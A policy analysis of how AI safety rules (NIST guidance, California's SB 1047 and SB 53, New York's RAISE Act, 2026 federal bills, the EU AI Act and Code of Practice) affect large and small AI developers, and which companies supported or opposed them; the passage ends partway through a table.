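Some details of NIST's second draft would probably have helped a small team. NIST suggests starting with automated or cheaper tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are unclear or point to a risk. A firm that adapts another company's model can start from the information that company shares. A developer may also replace a recommended practice with its own, but NIST then suggests documenting it in similar detail and explaining why it works at least as well. A small team that chose a cheaper method might therefore save time on testing but spend some of it on this documentation.

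The first four objectives already listed 19 items of documentation, including a description of the expertise, resources and time available to each red team (the people who try to break a model's safeguards). NIST offers these items as examples, so a developer could produce fewer.

The new appendices describe ways to measure misuse risk and apply the guidance to chemical, biological and cyber threats. The main text is 21 pages long, and the last appendix begins on page 47. A small team that did not know how to test for cyber misuse could save much of the time it would spend looking for methods, but one whose model poses little risk of such misuse would mainly have more to read.

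NIST published the second draft in the last days of the Biden administration. The draft took its definition of a dual-use model from an executive order that Donald Trump soon revoked. Comments closed on 15 March 2025, and NIST's page for the guidance shows no final version.

### The 10,068 replies on the AI Action Plan

The new administration opened a much broader consultation on 6 February 2025, asking the public what a national AI Action Plan should include. According to NITRD, the federal office that helped run it, the plan aimed partly to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from holding back private innovation. Given that wording, companies had more reason to complain about burdens than to describe a rule that had helped them.

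The government published 10,068 replies in April. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, read 45 of them closely and used a language model to classify the full set. The model assigned each comment to Big Tech, Small Tech or Civil Society, and gave it up to two of six labels for its general outlook, such as "Accelerationist" or "Safety Advocate". It also flagged comments without a serious policy point. After some corrections by hand, the totals were:

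- 16 comments from Big Tech
- 249 from Small Tech
- 9,318 from Civil Society, which included private individuals
- 485 discarded as off-topic, unserious or too vague

Before choosing that model, the researchers compared its answers with those of a second one. Their answers matched about 99 percent of the time on the type of institution and about 85 percent on the outlook. This shows that the models applied the definitions consistently, but the definitions are poorly suited to studying small firms.

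"Small Tech" means every technology company outside a fixed list of 16, together with venture capital firms. The five Small Tech companies that Carvão and colleagues read closely were Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, ServiceNow, Snowflake and Workday, all of which employ thousands of people. Apple and Nvidia are not on the list of 16, so a comment from either would count as Small Tech. Trade associations count as Civil Society, even when their members are start-ups. The researchers' charts compare only the three broad groups, but the model could also tag a comment as coming from a start-up, and the data are published, so someone could attempt a better count.

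The analysis is more useful for showing how much large companies disagree. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon stressed speed and wanted few regulatory obstacles. Microsoft and IBM gave more weight to public trust and favored voluntary measures such as NIST's risk framework. IBM, for example, preferred voluntary impact assessments to compulsory outside audits. Anthropic was unusual in asking the government to require tests of capabilities that could threaten national security. The companies in the Small Tech group were no more united. One of them, ServiceNow, wanted voluntary standards, as IBM did.

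Investors made some of the strongest claims about start-ups. True Ventures, a venture capital firm, called compulsory assessments of algorithms' effects a "gut punch to startups", and warned that young companies could not afford large compliance budgets. General Catalyst, another investor, has a policy institute that wanted one national standard to replace state laws, partly to help "startups with limited resources". Investors see the accounts of many young companies, so they may know a lot about compliance costs. They also lose money when those costs rise, and have less direct reason to report that a safety requirement improved a product.

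*AI in every home*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, covers only the 755 comments from organizations and academics. Many of these commenters supported NIST's risk framework, and many saw a need for some safeguards on high-risk uses of AI. The organizations that replied therefore did not all oppose requirements, but IAPP did not separate small companies from large ones. The final plan, published in July 2025, contained no safeguards on high-risk uses.

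In a third analysis, *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) used software to find the main topics in the comments and in the plan. They found that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and that individuals' worries about AI's effect on their lives were less prominent. The main comparison treats the private sector as one group, so it cannot show whether the plan followed the concerns of small companies or of the largest ones. Shared topics are also weak evidence of influence, since the administration had announced its aims before anyone commented.

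### German companies ask for clearer rules

A 2026 European consultation gives a better idea of what smaller firms might want from a regulator. The European Commission had drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk under the AI Act. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) responded with *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a comment dated 20 July.

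DIHK wrote that many small and medium-sized firms fear they lack the money and expertise to meet the high-risk duties. It asked for clearer criteria, more examples from ordinary business, and free templates and checklists. For instance, it wanted the guidelines to state that the rules for safety-related products don't cover customer-support chatbots and email-drafting tools when they perform no safety function. It also wanted a list of systems the rules probably do cover, such as AI that controls a machine's emergency stop. Such help could save a small team many hours without removing any protection.

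DIHK also argued that tools which support human decisions should generally not count as high-risk if people keep meaningful oversight of them. The invented company that ranks CVs could use that argument, because a recruiter still chooses whom to interview. The company would save most of its compliance costs, but the law would no longer require it to check its data or manage the risk of unfair rankings. DIHK also proposed that a company which documents its system honestly should be able to rely on its own assessment, with penalties only for deliberate misrepresentation. That would reassure a careful small firm, but a firm that made a serious but honest mistake would also have less to fear.

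DIHK also warned that rigid expectations about data quality could cost companies a great deal "without necessarily leading to proportionate improvements in risk mitigation". It added that developers may have to keep rewriting the technical documentation because they change AI systems often. Both claims are plausible, but DIHK gave no measurements to support them.

DIHK's comment opens with a figure from its 2026 digitalization survey, in which 41 percent of companies already using AI expected it to raise their productivity strongly. The comment then describes legal uncertainty as one of the biggest barriers to adopting AI, but gives no figure for that. The 41 percent figure covers only expected gains from AI, so it isn't evidence of whether the AI Act helps or hinders companies' safety work.

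### What a comment can prove

To submit a useful comment, someone has to notice the consultation, read the draft, work out how it would affect the company and reply before the deadline. A large company can give this job to policy staff and lawyers, but in a small firm it may fall to the founder or to the engineer who would otherwise be testing the product.

*Lost in Translation* (2025), which compared AI consultations in three countries, found that the mix of respondents varied a great deal with each consultation's outreach and design. In Australia, 106 of the respondents were firms, just under a quarter of the total. Small firms may be missing from a consultation because they had no time or never heard about it, so their absence does not show that they were content with the draft.

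Researchers can also overlook small firms. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied the evidence cited in 2,664 comments to US agencies on AI. It excluded PDF comments shorter than two pages because earlier research suggested that these seldom contain much substance. This removed 10,452 comments. Most came from individuals, but 2,125 did not, and those averaged only 184 words, a length a busy founder might well write. The study also sorts commenters by type, not size, so it doesn't show how many were small firms.

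Trade associations can speak for small firms that could not afford to take part in consultations alone. Tran and colleagues found that trade associations and coalitions cited about 1.7 times as many sources as individual businesses did in comments of the same length. They cited more than three times as many legal sources, but not significantly more research. The researchers suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, and that the associations supply the legal argument.

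But a trade body's position may differ from that of its small members. Large members may pay more of the budget and have more staff to send to meetings, and a position that suits everyone is likely to leave out questions on which large and small members disagree. One such question is whether to exempt small firms, because large members might have to compete with the exempt firms. The AI Alliance stated that its comment was not intended to reflect the views of any particular member. A trade body speaks for small firms more convincingly if it reports how many it asked and what they answered, or if only small firms can join.

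Comments sometimes influence the final text. According to research that Tran and colleagues review, agencies respond to the number and content of comments, and well-resourced businesses have more influence. But in a study of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency told other researchers that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. A small firm without a legal team might therefore still submit useful comments if it had recorded how long each required test took and what faults the test found.

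Readers can check some claims in a comment without trusting the commenter, such as the claim that a developer cannot withdraw a model that others have already copied. But a claim that a practice would overwhelm start-ups depends on facts about hours, budgets and results that outsiders cannot see. The commenter also has a reason to exaggerate, since an agency is more likely to relax a rule that looks expensive.

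Even honest commenters usually have to predict a draft rule's effects, because it is not yet in force. When DIHK wrote about high-risk systems in July 2026, no company yet had to meet the duties for such systems. Measuring the effect on safety work would require comparing what small teams tested and repaired before and after the duties began, preferably alongside similar teams that the rule did not cover.

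## Which companies support or oppose binding safety laws, and why?

Companies can ask for changes to nonbinding guidance without rejecting it, but they have to decide whether they want a bill to pass. Since 2024, the largest AI developers have often disagreed about American safety bills, and Anthropic has supported them more readily than OpenAI, Google or Meta. Investors and trade associations have made much of the case against regulation on behalf of small firms, though founders of these firms have also signed letters and spoken at events.

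### SB 1047 split the large developers

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required much more than the laws that followed it. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a developer would have needed safeguards and a way to shut the model down before training began, and would have had to hire an outside auditor. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model caused serious harm, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offense.

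OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in an August 2024 letter, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier AI and that a state law could drive engineers and companies out of California. Google objected too. Meta was especially worried about open models, because developers might stop publishing model weights if they could be liable for what strangers did with them. Anthropic first asked for changes, including less enforcement before any harm occurred. After lawmakers made many of those changes, it told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Elon Musk, who owned the rival developer xAI, also backed the bill.

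The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against SB 1047. Y Combinator, which funds and coaches new companies, organized a letter opposing the bill that more than a hundred founders signed. Few of those founders could have spent $100 million training a model. One of their main worries was the same as Meta's, because many start-ups build products on open models that large companies give away.

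When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. A law that met this objection would cover more small developers than SB 1047 did.

### What lawmakers changed to pass SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced a narrower bill in 2025, SB 53, which mainly required disclosure. Lawmakers then narrowed it further to address opponents' objections. The committee's September 2025 analysis lists the changes, and the table shows which developers probably gained most from each.

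| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | Version of September 2025 | Who probably gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million | Mid-sized developers |
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None | Large developers |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million | Large developers |
| Risk assessments for internal use of models | Published | Summaries sent to the state in confidence | Large developers |
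| Who can change the definition of a covered developer | Attorney general | Legislature, with advice from a state department | Developers near the thresholds |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the narrower bill. In its letter, the company contrasted the bill's disclosure duties with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It wrote that SB 53 would formalize what it and several other laboratories already did. It argued that without a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. It also approved of the exemptions for smaller companies.

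No other large AI developer appears on the committee's list, either for or against. The opposition came from business associations. Five opposed the bill outright, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, and four more opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. Google and Meta belong to one of those four, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). A company can oppose a bill through an association without putting its own name on the list. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

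In a joint letter, CCIA, the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology group TechNet acknowledged that the bill had improved, but objected that it still focused on the developer's size instead of the model's risk. They argued that small companies can build powerful models too, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The experts Newsom appointed after his veto had made the same point. The groups also thought $1 million was too large a fine for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. They wanted the bill to state that a developer is not responsible for a model that an unrelated company has substantially modified.

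That last request matters to small firms because many of them modify other companies' models. If the original developer's duties ended once someone else changed the model, nobody would have those duties unless a later law assigned them to the firm that made the change.

A few small companies supported SB 53, including Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, and Scorecard, which sells tools for testing AI systems. Most of the other 50 or so supporters were unions, children's groups and organizations concerned with AI safety. These companies are too few to represent start-ups in general, and a firm that sells testing tools may gain customers when a law makes developers focus more on safety.

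OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025, asking California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead of setting its own rules. The final law allows the state to recognize some federal rules as equivalent. After Newsom signed it, both OpenAI and Meta commented on it approvingly. Andreessen Horowitz said the law was thoughtful in some of its treatment of start-ups, but still warned that regulating how companies develop AI could drive start-ups out of the market and entrench the largest developers.

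### New York's RAISE Act and the European call for a pause

The dispute in New York followed a similar course. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $30 million. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz said it would hurt the United States in its competition with other countries. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that such large fines could threaten smaller companies. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that he had designed it to exclude them. Six months later, after Governor Hochul had negotiated a version much closer to California's, Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the new version and called for a federal law.

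A company's public statements may reveal only part of what its leaders want. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against the act's other main sponsor, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress. Brockman gave the money personally, so the donation does not prove that OpenAI opposed the act.

In Europe, the best-known appeal for a delay came from companies that mostly use AI. In a July 2025 letter, the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission for a two-year pause before important parts of the AI Act took effect. They described Europe's digital rules as unclear and overlapping. General Catalyst, an investor in Mistral, had led the creation of the group behind the letter. The Commission refused at first, but a year later the EU delayed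 the duties for high-risk systems. It left those for general-purpose models in place.

Small firms that make high-risk systems gained at least as much from the delay as the companies that signed the letter, because the Act covers them too. The signatories' complaint about unclear rules also applies to a firm of 30 people. But a pause would have freed both careful and careless firms from checks on products such as hiring tools, and the signatories could not show how much safety work those checks would displace.

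### The federal bills of 2026

Congress had no leading frontier AI bill when California and New York passed their laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

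The draft became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. It combined national rules on transparency, audits and incident reports with duties that varied by the developer's size. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

By early December there were three main proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three would override stronger state laws. All would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The table compares them with a draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in October.

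| | Who evaluates models | How the government can stop a model | State laws on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators, whom developers may pay | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court | Overrides many of them |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Stronger laws remain |
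| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before release | Stronger laws remain |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release | Stronger laws remain |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three bills. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. But most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. Its one Republican backer makes it the only one of the three with formal support from both parties.

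### Anthropic's leaked draft

Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill on 16 October. A company spokesperson confirmed that the bill represented proposals Anthropic had been making to lawmakers since June (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 defines as catastrophic. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that no other agency or official could suspend a model under the draft.

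Safety advocates objected strongly. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, collects their main arguments:

- Evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- A court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.
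- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Only Congress could strengthen the rules, while many state laws would lose their force.

Hashim concluded that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of safety, but thought parts of the draft, including its provisions on company security and on AI systems that do AI research, were better than the original FRONTIER Act.

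Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his statement. Cimino said that congressional offices had asked to see the company's ideas as legislative text, and that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws to make clear that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut a model down. He defended the use of courts because the power to halt a model is substantial and officials could abuse it, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. He also accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds.

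Cimino had compared the court process with the one for urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz objected that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, and would therefore let the government stop a model first and have the developer challenge the order in court afterwards. The choice depends on whether it would be worse to leave a dangerous model in use for some extra days or to let officials halt a safe one for political reasons. Anthropic has a commercial interest in avoiding the second error, though a company with no such interest could reasonably fear it too.

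### Do large companies support rules that entrench them?

Many opponents of regulation suspect that large companies support it because they can afford to comply and their rivals cannot. David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI adviser, made this argument about Anthropic's proposals on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that companies with more resources could absorb the costs more easily, which would favor established companies over small ones. This reasoning is sound where compliance costs are fixed.

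Large companies' record fits this strategy poorly, which would lead them to support binding laws and resist exemptions for small firms. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and their industry's associations fought SB 53. Anthropic supported SB 53 and praised its exemptions. The large developers were divided again in late 2026 over a Massachusetts proposal that would make them hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

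The joint letter from the three business groups better fits the charge of planning to burden competitors, because the groups wanted SB 53 to depend less on a developer's size. Without a revenue test, the law would have placed heavier duties on some of their members' smaller rivals. But the letter is weak evidence of such a plan, because the groups were trying to change or stop the bill and independent experts shared their concern that small developers can build dangerous models.

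SB 53's exemptions are the strongest answer to the charge that large AI developers support safety laws to hold back smaller rivals. The law requires a safety framework only from the largest developers, which gives smaller ones a cost advantage, and it exempts most start-ups entirely.

It is harder to dismiss the narrower argument that a law could spare start-ups and still help the largest companies against the challengers closest to catching up with them. Suppose that a framework, the assessments behind it and an audit cost $5 million a year. That is about 1 percent of revenue for a developer that has just passed $500 million, but 0.01 percent for one with $50 billion. Anthropic's remark that SB 53 would formalize existing practice could mean that the law would stop rivals from gaining an advantage by cutting back on safety. It could also mean that the law would cost Anthropic less than a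 competitor that had to build the same program from nothing.

Whether a rule is good does not depend on Anthropic's motives. A company may gain from a law that also makes its competitors' products safer, and one that sincerely wants safety may propose a law that unintentionally burdens small firms.

### Why start-ups object to laws that do not cover them

Some founders expect their companies to grow, so they oppose even laws that exempt them now. A start-up's value depends partly on what investors think it could become, so a duty that begins at $500 million in revenue may matter to a company that earns $5 million. The effect is probably small for the CV company in the earlier example, which has no plans to train a large model, and larger for a laboratory that hopes to compete with OpenAI.

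Other objections concern suppliers. If a law led Meta to stop publishing model weights, start-ups that build on those weights would have to pay for a replacement, even if the law never mentioned start-ups. A supplier might also pass on its costs or restrict how customers can change its models. But small customers also benefit when a supplier has to test its models and publish the results. Opponents of SB 1047 described the harms to customers more often than the benefits, and neither side could measure either before a law took effect.

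Founders also tend to discuss all AI regulation together. Axios' *Startups fear new AI rules will entrench big tech* describes a New York event on 3 June 2026 where several founders complained about conflicting state rules. Josh Schwartz, the head of Phaselaw, thought it nearly impossible for a company to comply with every privacy law that applied to it. He may be right, but privacy laws apply to many small firms, unlike the state laws on frontier models. A national standard for frontier developers would not solve his problem.

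Two founders at the event did raise points that concern frontier AI. Mehdi Jamei of Veris AI wanted start-ups to have access to new models before the public does, arguing that they would fall behind if regulators gave large companies access first. A law that requires testing or approval before release could create such a gap if a developer used its own model, or shared it with large partners, while everyone else waited. Dmitri Mirakyan of Creed saw many attempts to use regulation to raise barriers to entry, but he did not oppose all legislation. He argued that the most valuable AI law would help people change careers.

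The American Innovators Network, a lobby group whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, paid for the discussion that Axios reported and had a stake in its subject. An adviser to the group told the audience that start-ups felt shut out of AI policy. Axios does not present the discussion as a survey.

Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz know many young companies well, but their interests are broader than a typical small firm's. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral as well as in many start-ups, so it could benefit from weaker rules on frontier developers even if those rules had no effect on the smallest companies. An investor may also care most about the one company in a hundred that becomes very large, which is also the one most likely to cross the threshold at which a safety law applies.

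### Would a lower compute threshold reach start-ups?

Anthropic proposed lowering the threshold for large developers' models to 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. In October, Sacks wrote on X that some of the ideas in the company's draft might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) takes this to mean that the draft would cover start-ups far below the threshold. But the word "eventually" suggests Sacks meant that ordinary start-ups will one day train models above the threshold.

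A rough calculation shows why that could happen. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 x 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A training run of 10^25 operations then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs roughly $14 million, compared with $140 million for 10^26. A well-funded start-up can afford $14 million, and the cost will fall as chips improve. Most small firms, which adapt or rent existing models, would stay well below the threshold.

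The effect of a lower compute threshold on start-ups that crossed it would depend on whether the law also had a revenue test. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 operations and kept its other rules, a hypothetical 60-person laboratory with small sales and a model trained with 3 x 10^25 operations would have to publish a short transparency report and report serious incidents. Without the revenue test, it would also need a full safety framework. Congress could therefore address much of Sacks's objection by keeping the test.

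According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks wants to hold AI companies accountable through product liability instead of a system of government approval. A small firm would then have no forms to file in advance. But liability usually has no compute threshold, so a claim could bankrupt a start-up whose product injured someone.

### Why compute thresholds age

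A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated because developers use more computing power each year, so more of them cross it. They also learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so some dangerous models may stay below the threshold.

Our World in Data, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the computing power used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. A developer whose training runs grew that fast would go from 10^24 to 10^25 operations in about 19 months. The highest estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about 9.4 x 10^26 operations. This supports Sacks's statement that 10^25 is about 100 times below the leading models, at least for the largest ones.

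But the largest training runs are a poor guide to what smaller ones can produce. On 4 December 2026, four days after Sacks's remarks, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders had generally assumed higher figures. Epoch AI has no estimate for about half of the notable models in its database, many of them among the newest, so other companies' efficient models may be just as hard to identify.

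One reader in the discussion that followed *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the word "most" in the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's largest models exceeding 10^26. The figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves by practicing tasks, so the company did not reach it by leaving that stage out.

California's law requires a safety framework, transparency reports and incident reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it can cover a company but not several of its most capable models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

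McCandlish also argued that a threshold of 10^25 might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. He believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its peers, so more of its models probably fall between the two thresholds. This is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic chose the figure to hurt its competitors. But Anthropic already has a framework and staff to write reports, so covering another model would cost it relatively little, while a developer new to the law would have to start from scratch.

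Lowering the threshold would also solve the problem only for a while. Suppose developers need a third as many operations each year to reach the same capability. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 x 10^25 after one year and 1.1 x 10^25 after two, and would soon fall below the new threshold as well.

The case for then including the small companies that can afford such a model depends on what makes a model dangerous. Sacks's argument assumes that the rules should track the most advanced models, so a model 100 times smaller than the leaders deserves less attention. That makes sense if governments and companies use the leading models to defend themselves against weaker ones. But if a certain level of capability is enough to help someone make a biological weapon, a model that reaches it remains dangerous after better models appear, whoever trained it. In that case, exempting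 small developers becomes harder to justify each year.

Lawmakers could base duties on a model's abilities instead of its training compute, but abilities are harder to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories set voluntary limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan considers loss a useful research tool but notes that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Tests of dangerous skills would measure the risk more directly, but they would add a cost for small developers that a compute threshold avoids. A small team can estimate its training operations from its computing bills, but it might need biologists and security experts to find out whether a capability threshold applied.

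## What have large and small developers done once the rules applied?

The rules already in force, California's SB 53 and the EU's duties for makers of general-purpose models, fall mainly on large companies. The EU's high-risk duties, which would apply to a company that ranks CVs, begin only in December 2027, so nobody can yet observe how such a company would respond to them. So far, the evidence is mostly signatures, published safety frameworks and a few disputes about whether companies kept their promises.

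### What a company gains by signing the EU's Code

Independent experts wrote the EU's Code of Practice, which was published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes its three chapters. The Transparency chapter provides a form for documenting a model, and the Copyright chapter offers ways to comply with EU copyright law. Any maker of general-purpose models can use these two chapters to show that it meets its duties under Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter is for the few companies that must also meet Article 55 because their models pose systemic risk.

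In its answers to questions about signing the Code, the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow it. The Commission also said that early signatories would not necessarily break their commitments if they did not carry out every measure immediately. A company that does not sign must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures. It may also face more requests for information and for access to test its models.

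These terms make refusal relatively burdensome for a small developer. The 60-person laboratory in the earlier example would still have to study the Code to make that comparison, and then defend every difference.

The drafters also made some allowances for size, since the AI Act requires a code's reporting commitments to reflect differences in companies' size and capacity. The safety chapter's introduction allows SMEs and small mid-caps simpler ways of complying, such as exemptions from some reporting commitments. The copyright chapter calls for measures proportionate to the provider's size. These allowances reduce paperwork more than testing, because a small laboratory whose model poses systemic risk still has to evaluate the model.

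### Which companies signed, and which left

The Commission's first list, from August 2025, had 26 names. By September 2026 the list had 21, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. The lists don't give the companies' sizes, so the sorting by size in this table is approximate.

| Size | August 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large or mid-sized | Almawave, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Fastweb, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, ServiceNow, Writer | The same 12 |
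| Near the EU's limit for an SME | Aleph Alpha, Domyn | Aleph Alpha, Domyn, LINAGORA |
| Apparently small | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Bria AI, Cyber Institute, Dweve, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, Open Hippo, Pleias, Re-AuditIA, Virtuo Turing | AI Studio Delta, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo, Pleias |

The firms that left were all apparently small, and most left after April 2026. The European Commission's page still listed 28 companies that month. Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA and a firm called re-inventa had joined by then, and only Re-AuditIA had left. By September, re-inventa and seven of the original signatories had disappeared from the page, and AI Studio Delta had joined.

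The European Commission gives no reasons for the changes. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and the Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since August 2026, so some firms may have left to avoid attention. But companies could also sign the Code if they only might make a general-purpose model in future. None of the firms that left is well known for training one, and a firm without such a model has no duties that the Code could help it meet. The departures are therefore weak evidence that the Code is too burdensome for small developers.

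A company whose models pose no systemic risk may still volunteer for the safety chapter if it names the models it will cover. A small firm doing so would be good evidence that some small teams want more safety structure than the law requires. No public record appears to identify a small firm that has volunteered. Except for xAI, the Commission's list doesn't show which chapters each company signed, so a small firm could have volunteered without outsiders knowing.

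Meta is the best-known company to refuse to sign the Code. It complained that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe had chosen the wrong course on AI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, also objected that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the AI Act.

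Google similarly worried that the Act and the Code might slow AI development in Europe, but it signed the Code. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company thinks the Code is good policy. Meta refused to sign the Code but later signed a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content. The European Commission reports that about half of that second code's signatories are small and recent companies. Small firms may have found it more relevant because many more companies publish AI-generated content than train general-purpose models.

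### What companies had already promised in Seoul

What companies did without a mandate is a baseline for judging what a mandate adds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more later made the same promise, which no regulator could enforce with fines.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of these frameworks. Twelve developers, all among the 20 that made the Seoul commitments, had published a framework by September 2026.

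| First framework | Developers |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| June and July 2024 | Naver, Magic |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, xAI (a draft) |
| None in Zhu's collection | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Seven of the 12 first frameworks appeared within about two weeks of the Paris deadline. This suggests that a voluntary promise can prompt companies to act if it is public and has a deadline, although eight of the 20 companies published no framework. At least four of the 20 (Magic, Inflection AI, Mistral AI and xAI) had fewer than 250 staff in 2024. Two of these four published a framework, compared with 10 of the other 16. With so few small companies, that difference is only weak evidence that company size matters.

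Magic, a start-up that trains coding models, had about two dozen staff when it published its policy in July 2024, seven months before the deadline. Under the policy, once a model scored above 50 percent on a public coding benchmark, Magic would add a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities before going much further. A small team could check the benchmark with little effort and put off the more demanding work until its models were strong enough to need it. Magic's example shows that a very small developer can plan its safety work in writing without a mandate, but the company was unusually well funded and had chosen to make the promise.

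### What changed in the frameworks after SB 53

California's law required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and most already had one. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance cases, reproduces the legislature's finding that major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some did not report enough. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) that the covered companies were "basically already doing these things".

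A framework's existence in 2026 therefore doesn't prove that SB 53 worked. Changes in the frameworks might be better evidence, and the table lists some changes from Zhu's collection and the companies' announcements.

| Developer | Document | Change from earlier practice |
|---|---|---|
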